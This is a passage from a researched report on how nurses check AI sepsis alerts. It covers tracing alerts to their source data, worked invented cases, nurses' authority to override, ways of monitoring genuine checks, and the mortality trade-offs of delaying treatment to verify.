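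The same physicians praised the references for letting them verify the content, so clinicians can evidently value links they don't often use. In the interview study *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, some doctors checked the cited sources, while others relied on their own knowledge, a second reading or gut feeling.

The wait for the text is a smaller obstacle. Scout took a median of 39.9 seconds to respond, and one response in ten took more than two and a half minutes. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) warns that a version of its citation system that was 9.5 times slower than the standard one might be unusable in urgent care. But if a sepsis model runs once an hour, the software can prepare the links before it sends the alert, and a 40-second delay would hardly matter.

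The nurse's own time is harder to save. Verma and colleagues put the references at the bottom of the summary, and physicians asked to be able to see them by hovering over the text instead of scrolling down. They also wanted to know who had written each source note. A sepsis alert is short enough to show the source text and its author without a click. For the woman with the hip operation, it could read: "Hip wound leaking pus (nurse, 13:30: 'Pus at lower end of hip wound, swab sent')." Registered nurses, who receive most sepsis alerts, were not part of Scout's hospital-wide launch in July 2026, although some had used it earlier. Even a study of that launch would therefore reveal little about them.

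## How a nurse checks a sepsis alert

Labels, times, factor lists and quoted notes are useful to a nurse only if they help her decide what to do about the patient. She needs a set sequence for checking them and the authority to act on what she finds.

### The check in order

The sequence below is reasonable but untested. It assumes the nurse has already glanced at the patient. If the patient is hard to wake, struggling to breathe, or grey and clammy, the nurse calls for help at once and checks the alert later.

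1. Compare the name and number on the alert with the patient's wristband. After a bed swap, a monitor may still be sending readings to the previous occupant's record.
2. Find out when the software computed the score, and whether newer results have arrived since.
3. Find the values that raised the score.
4. Check that each one is recent, and that it is plausible beside earlier readings.
5. Repeat any doubtful measurement, if possible with a different device, because a faulty probe will give the same wrong answer twice.
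6. Look for another cause, such as a recent operation, bleeding, a long-term illness, a new drug or a transfusion.
7. Examine the patient for signs that may not be in the data: confusion, mottled skin, a hot wound, an inflamed drip site.
8. Escalate, re-measure at a set time, or dismiss the alert with a written reason.

Some hospital staff already do part of this check without instructions. *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts* (Lazzarino, Borek and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 13 nurses and nine consultants (senior doctors) at three English hospital trusts. One emergency consultant described using the observations chart to work out which readings had triggered an alert, then judging whether they fitted how the patient looked. Participants found this quicker and safer when the history, trends and test results were all in one record.

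### A false low blood pressure

In an invented case, a 45-year-old woman is asleep two days after surgery to remove her gallbladder. An automatic cuff reads 94/52 at 03:30. At 04:00 her sepsis score rises from 0.31 to 0.63, just over the alert threshold of 0.60. The alert lists the blood pressure first, beside an earlier reading of 112/70 from 23:00. Her pulse of 70 and temperature of 36.7 °C, also taken at 03:30, are normal.

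The nurse doubts the reading because the pulse is steady, and the heart usually speeds up when blood pressure falls. She finds the woman lying on her left side with the cuff on her right arm, about 20 cm above her heart. A cuff reads roughly 0.77 mmHg too low for every centimetre it sits above the heart, so the position lowered the reading by about 15 mmHg. The nurse turns her onto her back, waits a few minutes and gets 110/67 at 04:08, then 111/68 in the other arm.

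The second repeat reading matters because someone who rechecks only alarming values, and stops at the first normal one, will sometimes replace a true low pressure with one that is high by chance. Here the two repeat readings agree, and the cuff's position above the heart explains the low one. The woman is awake, talking normally and in no new pain. The nurse marks the 94/52 as an error without deleting it, and dismisses the alert with the note "Cuff above heart. Repeat 110/67 and 111/68. Alert, no new pain." The nurse checks again at 05:00, when the score is back to 0.32.

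### Correct values that support sepsis

Suppose the pulse of 118 recorded for the 71-year-old man who had bowel surgery was correct. His nurse opens the 15:00 alert at 15:02 and sees that the temperature reading is almost six hours old, so she takes a full set of observations.

| Measurement | Latest in the record | New reading at 15:08 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 38.4 °C at 09:10 | 38.6 °C |
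| Pulse | 118 at 14:05 | 122 |
| Blood pressure | 126/74 at 14:05 | 102/58 |
| Breaths per minute | 18 at 14:05 | 26 |

The patient can no longer name the day, though he could at lunchtime. The old temperature was a good reason to doubt the alert, but a new reading strengthened the case for sepsis. A nurse who dismissed every alert that used an out-of-date value would have made a serious mistake here.

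Internal bleeding could also explain the pulse, the lactate and the falling blood pressure. She doesn't have to choose between bleeding and sepsis, because both need a surgeon immediately. At 15:10 she phones the surgeon, says the sepsis model flagged the patient and then gives her own findings. She adds that the last lactate came from blood drawn at 12:50, so the surgeon orders a new one along with blood cultures.

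### Correct values with two explanations

A 39-year-old man with newly diagnosed leukaemia is waiting to start chemotherapy. At 11:00 his score is 0.74. The laboratory results come from blood drawn at 09:30, and the vital signs were taken at 10:45. His nurse repeats the pulse and temperature and gets the same figures, so she has no reason to suspect the data.

| Value | If leukaemia is the cause | If sepsis is the cause |
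|---|---|---|
| White cells 61 × 10⁹/L (normal is about 4–11) | Cancerous cells are filling the blood | The body is making more cells to fight an infection |
| Platelets 38 × 10⁹/L (normal is about 150–400) | The diseased bone marrow makes too few | Sepsis is using them up, a sign of organ dysfunction |
| Pulse 108 | Severe anaemia makes the heart work harder | The heart is responding to infection |
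| Temperature 37.9 °C | Leukaemia can cause a fever by itself | An infection is starting |

Yesterday's white cell count of 58 and platelet count of 41 favour leukaemia as the explanation for the alert. The patient feels no different from yesterday, his blood pressure is his usual 124/76, and the skin around his drip is clean. But leukaemia also makes infection more likely, because the cancerous white cells do not fight it properly, so the nurse still has reason to take the alert seriously.

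Tracing the alert to its source data cannot show whether the patient has sepsis. The examination makes sepsis less likely, but not unlikely enough for the nurse to dismiss the alert on her own. At 11:15 she calls the haematology doctor, explains that the blood counts are close to yesterday's, and asks whether to take cultures. They agree to take them, to repeat his vital signs every 30 minutes, and to start antibiotics if his temperature reaches 38.0 °C or he looks worse. At noon they still do not know whether the alert was correct. Their plan is close to the 2026 guideline's advice for possible sepsis.

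### Two reported cases

In June 2023 *The Wall Street Journal* reported a similar real case, which *Nurses vs. AI* in Becker's Hospital Review summarises. An alert flagged sepsis in a patient of Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. She was sure that the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not taken his leukaemia into account. As she understood the rules, she needed a doctor's approval to override it and could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew his blood for testing, although this exposed him to a risk of infection, and the test was negative.

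The alert may have been reasonable even though the test was negative. Most patients who should be tested for sepsis don't have it, and leukaemia raised this patient's risk. Beebe's stronger complaint was that the alert gave no reason: "I can't know why. I just have to do it." If she had seen that it was based on his white cell count, for example, she could have phoned a doctor with a specific argument.

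The other case happened at a Dignity Health hospital in Henderson, Nevada, where Adam Hart worked in the emergency department. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* gives the fullest account. The computer flagged an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure as she arrived by ambulance, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. He saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant her kidneys could not clear a large volume of fluid, and the excess might have ended up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

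The Associated Press version, *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (Perrone, 2025), reports that the doctor's intervention led to a slow infusion of fluids instead. The hospital would not discuss the case with Scientific American, but said AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgment.

Neither account establishes that the alert was wrong, though both present this as a failure of AI. The woman's blood pressure was low, and a dialysis catheter is a common route for infection, so she may well have had sepsis. The danger came from the fluids that the protocol prescribed in response to the alert, and Hart caught the problem by examining her. Even a perfect trace to the source data would have confirmed the low blood pressure without changing the plan to give fluids.

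### What nurses say they need

Beebe had a similar complaint about the BioButton, a chest sensor that UC Davis tried on her unit in 2023. Its notifications flagged changes in vital signs without showing which ones mattered, she told Scientific American. The hospital dropped it after about a year, saying its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, estimated that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Policy still required bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which took them away from patients they already knew were at high risk. Kaiser replied that it tests its systems rigorously and that decisions stay with the care teams.

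These stories come from very few people. Beebe, a union representative, appears in all three press accounts. Her union belongs to National Nurses United, which Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, describes as one of the earliest and most forceful labour critics of AI at work, though not an opponent of every use.

In early 2024 National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 of its members. Among nurses whose employers used scores to predict outcomes or complications, 40% reported that they could not modify a score to reflect their own judgment. Nurses should not be able to edit a sepsis score, because then nobody could measure how accurate the model was. They do need to be able to correct a wrong input and to record their disagreement beside the unchanged score.

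The AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the AI industry, published *AI Comes for Nursing* in November 2026. In it, Wells and Park (2026) argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools, without guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error. According to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), the research consisted of eight focus groups with 16 nurses in six states and a workshop with about 60, all members of National Nurses United. Wells and Park acknowledge that they cannot tell how common the nurses' experiences are. HCA Healthcare, whose scheduling software the report criticises, objected that the comments of 16 union members are not a reasonable measure of a tool's effect.

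The objection is right that 16 people are too few to show how common the problem is, but they can still show that it exists. The report is also weaker evidence about sepsis alerts because its three detailed studies cover scheduling, patient monitoring and charting. Its statement about responsibility cites the union's 2024 survey and a Scientific American article, so it does not independently confirm either.

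Staff interviewed in England were more favourable to alerts, but investigators at the trusts chose whom to invite, which may have skewed the sample towards favourable views. Participants called the alert one piece of the puzzle and never a substitute for experience. Junior staff said it gave them the confidence to call a senior colleague, and one nurse thought it helpful that juniors "cannot ignore it".

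Health professionals in *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* wanted alerts that do not block their work, and direct feedback on how they had responded. Nurses there preferred alerts tied to an established protocol, such as taking blood, as long as the alert considered the patient's whole condition. This preference is compatible with the union's complaints about protocols, because a protocol saves thought in the ordinary case but does harm when the patient is an exception.

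Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, sees promise in sepsis models (Hagland, 2026, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*). In his example, a patient's heart rate climbs from 87 to 92, 107 and 125 over six hours, and only the last reading sets off an ordinary alarm. But he worries that companies build tools without nurses and then hand them over.

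### Authority to disagree

Checking a sepsis alert is worthwhile only if the result can change what happens next. If a nurse must draw blood and start fluids whatever she finds, checking delays treatment for patients who have sepsis and doesn't spare the others unnecessary treatment, so she would be right to skip it. Requiring nurses to act on every alert therefore encourages the automation bias that hospitals warn staff against. Clinicians quoted by Becker's Hospital Review expected that staff punished for overriding an algorithm would come to rely on it more.

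Lazzarino and colleagues distinguish three alert designs. A hard-stop alert blocks further action, either entirely or until someone else, such as a senior doctor, approves an override. A soft-stop alert lets the user continue after entering a response, often chosen from a list. A passive alert appears in the record and requires no response. The soft stop suits the check described above because the nurse has to give a reason but still makes the decision.

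Many nurses do not believe they are free to override an AI system. In a National Nurses United survey of 1,042 registered nurses, reported by Becker's Hospital Review, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they thought were against patients' interests. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17% could override the system, 31% could not, and 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor.

Nurses' understanding of a policy can differ from the policy itself. UC Davis told *The Wall Street Journal* that its sepsis protocol is recommended, not required, and that nurses face no discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they act "blatantly against standards of care". Beebe had understood the opposite. Even if the hospital described its policy accurately, the patient still had a blood test that his nurse thought was wrong. Permission to override an alert does not help patients if nurses do not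 know they have it, and nurses cannot be sure in advance what a manager will later call blatant. Adding this text to the alert would help: "You may dismiss this after examining the patient. If unsure, call the doctor on duty."

Nurses need authority to start some procedures as well as to hold treatment. Staff in *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* reported that treatment stalls when nurses have to wait for a doctor's order, cannot reach a doctor or are unsure of the chain of command. Some proposed letting nurses begin certain procedures without approval. With that authority, the surgical patient's nurse could take blood cultures while she waits for the surgeon, just as Hart should have been free to hold the fluids while someone found a doctor.

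### The hospitals' reply

Hospitals have a serious argument against letting nurses dismiss alerts freely. Alert fatigue will lead some nurses to dismiss true alerts, and a missed case of sepsis can kill. At the rate of true alerts in the TREWS test, testing the blood of every flagged patient would mean about four unnecessary tests for each useful one, which almost anyone would accept.

They can also point to evidence that alerts help. Bignami and colleagues describe a cluster-randomised emergency department study in which 68.4% of patients received antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert, compared with 60.1% without it, although the median time hardly changed (46 and 50 minutes). A larger randomised study tested CONCERN, a warning score based partly on how often and how nurses chart. The study covered nearly 60,000 patients and found a 35.6% lower risk of death, according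 to CU Anschutz's *Nurses power AI model to improve care of hospitalized patients*. It excluded oncology and transplant units, where patients like Beebe's are treated.

But these studies compared having an alert with not having one, and did not test whether hospitals should restrict the dismissal of alerts. CONCERN leaves the nurse to judge. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, its warnings prompt nurses to work out what is wrong, and when managers introduced it, they assured nurses that it was there to support their judgment.

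Giving nurses more freedom would not affect them all in the same way. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* classified 26.8% of the Romanian nurses in its sample as tending to over-trust AI, 41.0% as having balanced trust and 32.2% as resistant. The resistant group felt least safe speaking up in their teams. This is only an association, but it gives hospitals little reason to expect that pressure will reduce resistance. Jeff Breslin, a trauma nurse and a vice president of National Nurses United, has noticed over-trust in newer nurses who trust the algorithm over their own observations.

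The hospitals' argument is much stronger for some actions than for others. An unnecessary blood test does little harm to most patients, so testing by default is sensible even when the nurse has doubts. But a large volume of fluid can cause dangerous fluid buildup in a dialysis patient's lungs. A hospital could reasonably make the test hard to refuse while requiring someone to examine the patient before giving any fluid.

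### Who answers for a click

Suppose the surgical patient's nurse has five other patients. At 15:02 she clicks "Reviewed" to clear the message, intending to go to him next, but an emergency in another room keeps her away. By 17:30 he is in shock. The hospital's log shows an alert at 15:00, a review at 15:02 and no action. It will not show that the temperature reading was six hours old, or how many other alerts she received that afternoon, unless somebody designed it to.

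If she had given fluids to a dialysis patient because of an alert, she could be blamed for that as well. The hospital could cite its policy that clinicians make the final decision, and the manufacturer could cite the FDA-required statement that staff should not rely on the output alone. The nurse carries the responsibility in both cases, even if she had neither the information nor the permission to decide differently.

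ANA-New York, a professional association, advises nurses to question a doubtful AI output as they would a doubtful order, and says they remain responsible for their actions. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a nurse who questions an order can phone the person who wrote it, who can explain or withdraw it and shares responsibility for the result. The nurse has no one to call about an alert unless the hospital assigns someone, such as a rapid response nurse or the doctor on duty.

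A button labelled "Reviewed" is ambiguous, because the nurse could click it after reading the message, checking the data or examining the patient, or just to close the alert. Separate options would make her response clearer: "Seen, will check by 15:15", "Dismissed because…" and "Called Dr…". If she picks the first and has not recorded a check by 15:15, the software can alert a colleague. The record should also keep a copy of what the screen displayed when she clicked, so that an investigator can judge her decision by the information she had.

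### Telling checks from routine clicks

A hospital that wants to know whether its nurses really check alerts has four kinds of evidence, each of which can mislead.

| Evidence | Sign of a routine click | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the nurse opened the source data | Hardly anyone opens them, or alerts close within two seconds | She may have gone straight to the patient, or the alert may already show the main values |
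| Reasons for dismissal | Nearly everyone picks the first reason on the list | A short list may not contain the true reason |
| Outcomes of dismissed alerts | Dismissed patients have sepsis as often as other flagged patients | Few cases, and doctors may never test a dismissed patient |
| Simulated wrong alerts | Staff act on alerts with obvious planted faults | People look harder when they know it is a test |

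The reasons nurses give for dismissing alerts are far more informative when the hospital compares them with the record. If a nurse writes "repeat blood pressure normal", a new blood pressure should appear in the record within a few minutes of the alert. The gallbladder patient's nurse would pass this check, because the record has a reading of 110/67 at 04:08. If half of such dismissals on a ward have no matching measurement, the ward has a problem, though it may only be with charting.

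Changes in treatment are a poor measure of whether staff checked an alert. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, cites a survey in which 180 nurses and 107 other clinicians rated 362 sepsis alerts. 30% of the nurses and 9% of the others reported that an alert had changed what they did. Some of the rest may have checked carefully and found that the team was already treating the patient.

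Patient outcomes can show whether nurses dismiss alerts more accurately than chance. In the TREWS test, 19% of flagged patients had sepsis, which would be 38 out of 200. If nurses dismissed 120 of those 200 alerts without checking, about 23 of the dismissed patients would have sepsis. If only six did (5%), then 32 of the other 80 would have it (40%), and the nurses would clearly be telling patients apart. A dismissed patient would still be about seven times as likely to have sepsis as one who never set off an alert (0.7% in that test), which is a good reason to check the patient again an hour later.

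The count of six is probably too low, because patients whose alerts were dismissed are less likely to get the cultures and antibiotics that hospitals usually use to identify sepsis. Doctors would have to read a sample of these patients' records to find the missed cases.

Simulations avoid this difficulty because the right answer is known from the start. An instructor might give each nurse 20 alerts on invented patients, ten of them true and ten with a planted fault such as a mistyped pulse or a copied note. Both the true and the faulty alerts need scoring, because a nurse who dismisses all 20 catches every fault but misses every case of sepsis. A nurse who dismisses eight of the faulty alerts and one true one is checking well. The exercise belongs in training because a planted alert on a live ward could lead staff to give antibiotics to a healthy patient, or draw them away from a sick one.

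Monitoring how nurses work can make their charting less reliable. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports an August 2026 poll of 202 US nurses by Black Book Research, a market research company. Only 38% felt safe overriding AI, 57% had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 33% were less willing to report a near miss. To avoid negative flags, 52% had changed the order of care or the timing of their charting. If nurses time their entries to avoid flags, the times recorded beside blood pressure and temperature become unreliable and will mislead the next nurse who checks an alert.

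A hospital can reduce this risk by reporting results for whole wards, keeping them out of performance reviews, and telling nurses what happened to the patients whose alerts they dismissed. It can also check whether its own systems contribute to the results. For example, nurses on one ward may rarely open the source data because the link takes four clicks to reach.

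## How much checking an emergency allows

The nurse of the 71-year-old surgical patient spent about eight minutes checking his alert before she phoned the surgeon. If he had sepsis, it went untreated during that time. Whether this delay is justified depends on how quickly the risk of death rises without treatment, and on how much treatment harms flagged patients who turn out not to have sepsis.

### What an hour of delay costs

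The usual figure for delays in sepsis care comes from New York, where state regulations from 2013 required every hospital to adopt ways of rapidly identifying and treating severe sepsis and septic shock (Carreno, Nero and colleagues, 2023, *Three Year, Statewide, Assessment of Impact of Time to Sepsis Bundle Completion*). In 2017, Seymour and colleagues studied how long hospitals there took to complete the sepsis bundle, a set of steps that includes blood cultures, a lactate test and antibiotics. Each hour of delay was associated with a 4% increase in risk-adjusted hospital mortality, according to *Design and Implementation of a Real-time Monitoring Platform for Optimal Sepsis Care*. The increase is relative, so a 20% risk of death would become about 20.6%, not 24%.

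The study was observational, so the 4% may be too high or too low. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first, and those patients often die anyway, which makes speed look less useful than it is. But delays are more common on crowded, understaffed nights, when the rest of a patient's care also suffers, and this makes delay look more harmful than it is. Researchers can adjust for age or a lactate result but not for something nobody recorded, such as how ill the patient looked to the doctor.

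The harm from delay also varies between patients. *Time to treatment and mortality for clinical sepsis subtypes* linked faster treatment to lower mortality, particularly in one subtype. *Hour-1 bundle adherence was associated with reduction of in-hospital mortality* gave a much higher estimate from 178 patients in 17 Japanese intensive care units. Half of them received every part of the bundle within an hour, and 18.0% of that half died, compared with 30.3% of the others. After adjustment, missing the one-hour deadline was associated with 2.32 times the odds of death, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.09 to 4.95.

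A randomised trial avoids the problem of who gets treated first. Prescott and colleagues cite one with 872 emergency patients, in which a one-hour bundle brought antibiotics forward by 73 minutes. The risk of death was 0.81 times that of the comparison group, with an interval from 0.48 to 1.39. If the New York figure is right, 73 minutes should have lowered that ratio only to about 0.96. The trial was far too small to distinguish an effect that small from no effect or a large one.

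### Deadlines for antibiotics

The 2026 guideline's deadlines depend on whether the patient is in shock and how likely sepsis is. The list from SCCM also covers patients who probably have no infection:

| Patient | Antimicrobial drugs |
|---|---|
| In shock, and sepsis is at least possible | Immediately, ideally within one hour of recognition |
| Not in shock, sepsis probable or definite | Immediately, ideally within one hour of recognition |
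| Not in shock, sepsis possible | Investigate rapidly, then treat within three hours of first suspicion if concern persists |
| Not in shock, infection unlikely | Hold the drugs and monitor closely |

"Probable" means sepsis is the most likely diagnosis, and "possible" means another diagnosis is also likely. An alert that is right 12% of the time cannot by itself make sepsis the most likely diagnosis. So if the patient is not in shock, the alert alone supports a rapid investigation, and the one-hour deadline applies only after an examination or test result supports it. The recommendation does not specify whether an alert counts as the first suspicion of sepsis. A hospital could safely assume that it does and count the three hours from the alert.

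Kathryn Pendleton, who directs a medical intensive care unit at the University of Minnesota, told CHEST Physician that the new guideline has "backed off a bit" from insisting on antibiotics in the first hour. *Delays to Antibiotics in the Emergency Department and Risk of Mortality* reports that a task force of the Infectious Diseases Society of America declined to support the one-hour recommendation in the 2016 version, because an hour might be too short to investigate properly and patients might receive antibiotics they did not need. The paper also cites a study of children treated under New York's rules. Completing the whole bundle within an hour was associated with lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.59, 95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.93), but giving antibiotics within an hour had no clear association by itself (0.78, interval 0.55 to 1.12).

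### The trade-off per 100,000 flags

The New York figure allows a rough estimate of how many deaths checking might cause. Suppose that software flags 100,000 patients and 12% of the flags are correct, as with the first Epic model in Michigan. Suppose also that 20% of the patients with sepsis would die even with prompt treatment, and that each hour of delay raises the odds of death by 4%.

Then 12,000 of the flagged patients have sepsis. A 20% risk of death corresponds to odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. After a delay of *t* hours, the risk is:

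risk = (0.25 × 1.04ᵗ) ÷ (1 + 0.25 × 1.04ᵗ)

A one-hour delay gives a risk of 0.26 ÷ 1.26 = 20.63%, an increase of 0.63 percentage points, or about 76 extra deaths among the 12,000. A five-minute delay gives a risk of 20.05%, or about 6 extra deaths. The calculation assumes that the harm builds up evenly over time, although the New York figure is an average over longer delays.

Other assumptions give very different results:

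| Scenario | True flags | Deaths with prompt treatment | Rise in odds per hour | Extra deaths, 5 minutes | Extra deaths, 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 12% | 20% | 4% | 6 | 76 |
| More accurate alert | 19% | 20% | 4% | 10 | 121 |
| Less severe sepsis | 12% | 10% | 4% | 4 | 43 |
| Odds from the Japanese study | 12% | 20% | 132% | 137 | 2,005 |
| Flagged patients in shock | 60% | 40% | 10% | 114 | 1,385 |

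The Japanese row is an extreme case because it treats a missed one-hour deadline as exactly one hour of delay. In the last row, the 40% reflects the known mortality of septic shock, while the 60% and 10% are guesses. Shock still needs a separate rule because more of the flags are true, more of the patients die, and each minute probably matters more. With the last row's figures, a five-minute wait causes about 18 times as many deaths as under the starting assumptions.

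#### Unneeded treatment

The other 88,000 patients do not have sepsis. If staff treated every flagged patient immediately, these patients would all receive antibiotics, and many would receive large volumes of fluid. Antibiotics can cause allergic reactions, kidney damage and severe bowel infections, and their overuse breeds resistant bacteria. The harm per patient is hard to estimate, and Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure it in their COMPOSER study.

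Without a reliable figure for the harm from unneeded treatment, a hospital can calculate how often that treatment would have to kill for the check to save lives overall. Suppose a five-minute check spares half of the 88,000 patients unneeded treatment. The check breaks even if unneeded treatment kills one patient in 7,000, and saves lives overall if the death rate is higher. An hour's delay with the same benefit breaks even at one in 580. For patients in shock, only 40,000 flags are false, so a five-minute check that spared half of them would break even only if unneeded treatment killed one in 175. That death rate seems implausible for a first dose of antibiotics, so a patient in shock should receive it without waiting for a check. These figures include only deaths, and a hospital that also considers allergic reactions and resistance has more reason to check.

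#### Wrong dismissals

A check can cause far more deaths through its mistakes than through the time it takes. If staff dismiss a true alert and nobody recognises the sepsis for another six hours, the patient's risk of death rises from 20% to about 24% under the starting assumptions. If this happened in 1% of the 12,000 true cases, about 5 more people would die, nearly as many as from the five-minute wait.

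The nurses in the earlier example clearly told patients apart but still dismissed six of 38 true alerts. At that rate, staff would dismiss about 1,900 of the 12,000 true cases. If each dismissal led to a six-hour delay, the delays would cause about 76 deaths, the same as making every patient wait an hour. Repeating the observations an hour after a dismissal, as the gallbladder patient's nurse did, could prevent most of these deaths. A hospital that wants a safer check should therefore work on catching wrong dismissals before it tries to save a minute or two of the nurse's time.

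### Three workflows

Hospitals differ in who first responds to an alert. COMPOSER sent its alerts to emergency nurses (Boussina and colleagues), while TREWS sent alerts that a clinician could confirm (Adams and colleagues, 2022). At RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, the software contacted a rapid response team directly. Thomas Nahass and colleagues (2026) evaluated that system, and Rutgers Health published the institution's own account, *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*.

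| | COMPOSER | TREWS | RWJBarnabas |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to respond | Nurse | Clinician who confirms the alert | Rapid response team |
| Setting | 6,217 patients with sepsis, two emergency departments | Patients with sepsis alerts, five sites | 23,132 high-risk patients, 11 hospitals |
| Comparison | Before and after, against a forecast | Alerts confirmed within three hours against the rest | Before and after |
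| Hospital mortality | 9.5%, against a forecast of 11.4% | 3.3 percentage points lower | 23.1% before, 18.6% after |

Nurses chose "Will Notify MD Immediately" for about 55% of COMPOSER's alerts. The 1.9 percentage point reduction in mortality (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) is relative to a forecast of mortality without the software. Actual mortality fell by only 0.8 points, from 10.3%, and the rest of the difference comes from the forecast that it would otherwise have risen. The fall was significant at only one of the two hospitals.

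The mix of patients may also have changed. The study counted 5,065 patients with sepsis in the 705 days before the alerts began and 1,152 in the 145 days after, an increase from 7.2 to 7.9 a day. The later period ran from December to April, so winter infections could explain the increase. Alternatively, the alerts may have led doctors to culture and treat patients with milder illness, who then met the study's definition of sepsis and lowered the average mortality. The median organ-failure score was the same in both periods, which is some evidence against that explanation.

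Patients received antibiotics sooner when the nurse notified a doctor. For an 80-year-old man with a typical history, the researchers' model predicts 7.7 hours from arrival to antibiotics if the nurse notifies a doctor and 14.5 hours if she selects "No Infection Suspected". But nurses presumably notify doctors about the patients who look most septic, who would have been treated sooner anyway. The study does not report how many of the alerts that nurses did not pass on were true, so it cannot show how well nurses filtered the alerts.

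The TREWS study compared patients who all had alerts, an advantage over a before-and-after study, but nobody assigned alerts to early or late confirmation. A clinician is likely to confirm quickly when the sepsis is obvious or the ward is quiet, and a late confirmation may indicate an overstretched team whose patients would do worse for other reasons. The result suggests that a prompt response is better than a slow one. It cannot show whether confirming an alert before treatment is better than treating immediately, because no group skipped confirmation.

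RWJBarnabas in New Jersey used the Epic Deterioration Index, which predicts that a patient will get worse for any reason, not only sepsis. The software recalculates each score every 15 minutes. Becker's Hospital Review reports that team members receive a text message stating the main reason for the alert. After RWJBarnabas introduced the system, the share of high-risk stays in which the team was activated rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, without a significant increase in transfers to intensive care.

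More than 60% of high-risk stays still had no activation, so someone probably reviewed many of the messages and decided against a visit. The "automatic" call seems to have moved this check from the bedside nurse to a specialist team.

Mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, a 24% reduction in the odds of death. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the reduction was 18%. Other changes could explain part of the remaining reduction. The health system also introduced a sepsis alert and a process for reviewing deaths, according to *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, a note from AONL, a professional association of nurse leaders. The researchers credit the whole programme, including staff education.

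#### Stronger designs

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used a better method to study the same Epic score on four medical units in one hospital. It compared patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who should be almost equally ill. The rate of escalations, which included rapid response calls and transfers to intensive care, was about 10 percentage points lower for patients just above the threshold. This study counted fewer calls as success, although more calls to the team were part of the intended benefit in New Jersey, so hospitals should not judge a workflow by the number of calls alone.

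The best evidence that sepsis alerts can save lives comes from SCREEN, a randomised trial of 60,055 patients that Prescott and colleagues cite. Hospital units switched to electronic alerts at different times. The risk of death in hospital within 90 days was 0.85 times as high with the alerts as without them (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93). But the units also introduced staff education and feedback, and the trial did not compare different ways of checking an alert.

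To isolate the effect of verification, researchers would have to give two groups identical alerts and randomly assign one group to check before treating. Mortality would be an impractical outcome for such a trial. With the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, and the starting assumptions above, detecting the effect of an hour's delay would take about 63,000 patients with sepsis in each group. Detecting the effect of five minutes would take more than nine million. A realistic trial would instead measure the time to antibiotics, how many true alerts staff dismiss and how many patients they treat unnecessarily.

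### An alert that waited for blood results

Intermountain Medical Center, a 456-bed teaching hospital in Utah, delayed its sepsis alert so that staff would have more to check. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (Brown, Jones and colleagues, 2016) describes the system. It calculated the probability of sepsis from a few values, including blood pressure, temperature, pulse and white-cell count, then paged and emailed the charge nurse in the emergency department.

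The software originally ran its calculation one hour after arrival. By then, only about one patient in five had a white-cell count, and clinicians tended to reject alerts based on vital signs alone. Many expected lactate to separate true alerts from false ones, but fewer than 5% of patients without sepsis had a lactate result within the hour. The hospital moved the alert to 90 minutes after arrival to include more laboratory results.

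The extra half hour hardly improved the model's accuracy. But Brown and colleagues report that communication with clinicians, and clinicians' trust in the alert, "improved substantially". They did not measure trust, so this is only an impression. Still, it suggests that clinicians may ignore an early alert if it lacks the evidence they would use themselves.

The same assumptions about delay give a rough idea of whether the wait was worthwhile. Over 15 months, the hospital had 352 emergency encounters with severe sepsis or septic shock, and the alert caught 76.4% of them, or about 269. If the change delayed treatment by half an hour in all 269, it would have caused about 0.85 deaths. It would have prevented as many deaths as it caused if it stopped clinicians from wrongly dismissing 21 of the 269 alerts, again assuming that each dismissal delays treatment by six hours. That is about 8%, a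 modest change if clinicians really had been rejecting alerts without laboratory values.

For a patient already in shock, though, half an hour is too long to delay a warning. The hospital could have sent the first message on time and worded it as a request for a check: "Vital signs suggest sepsis. White-cell count not back. Examine the patient and send bloods." A second message could then have added the results. Clinicians might more readily accept an alert based on vital signs if it reads as a request for a blood test rather than as a diagnosis. The drawback is an extra interruption for each patient, in a department where the alert already produced a median of nearly ten false alarms a day.

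### Matching the check to the action

Responding to an alert involves several actions, and some do so little harm that a nurse can begin them immediately, before she has verified the alert.

| Action | Harm if the alert is false | Patient not in shock | Patient in shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the patient and repeat doubtful measurements | A few minutes of staff time | At once | At once |
| Take blood for cultures and lactate | Discomfort, and sometimes a contaminated culture | At once, unless the examination has already explained the alert | At once |
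| Call a doctor | Another interruption | If the check supports the alert or leaves doubt | At once |
| Give antibiotics | Side effects and resistance | After the check and a doctor's assessment | At once, ideally after drawing cultures |
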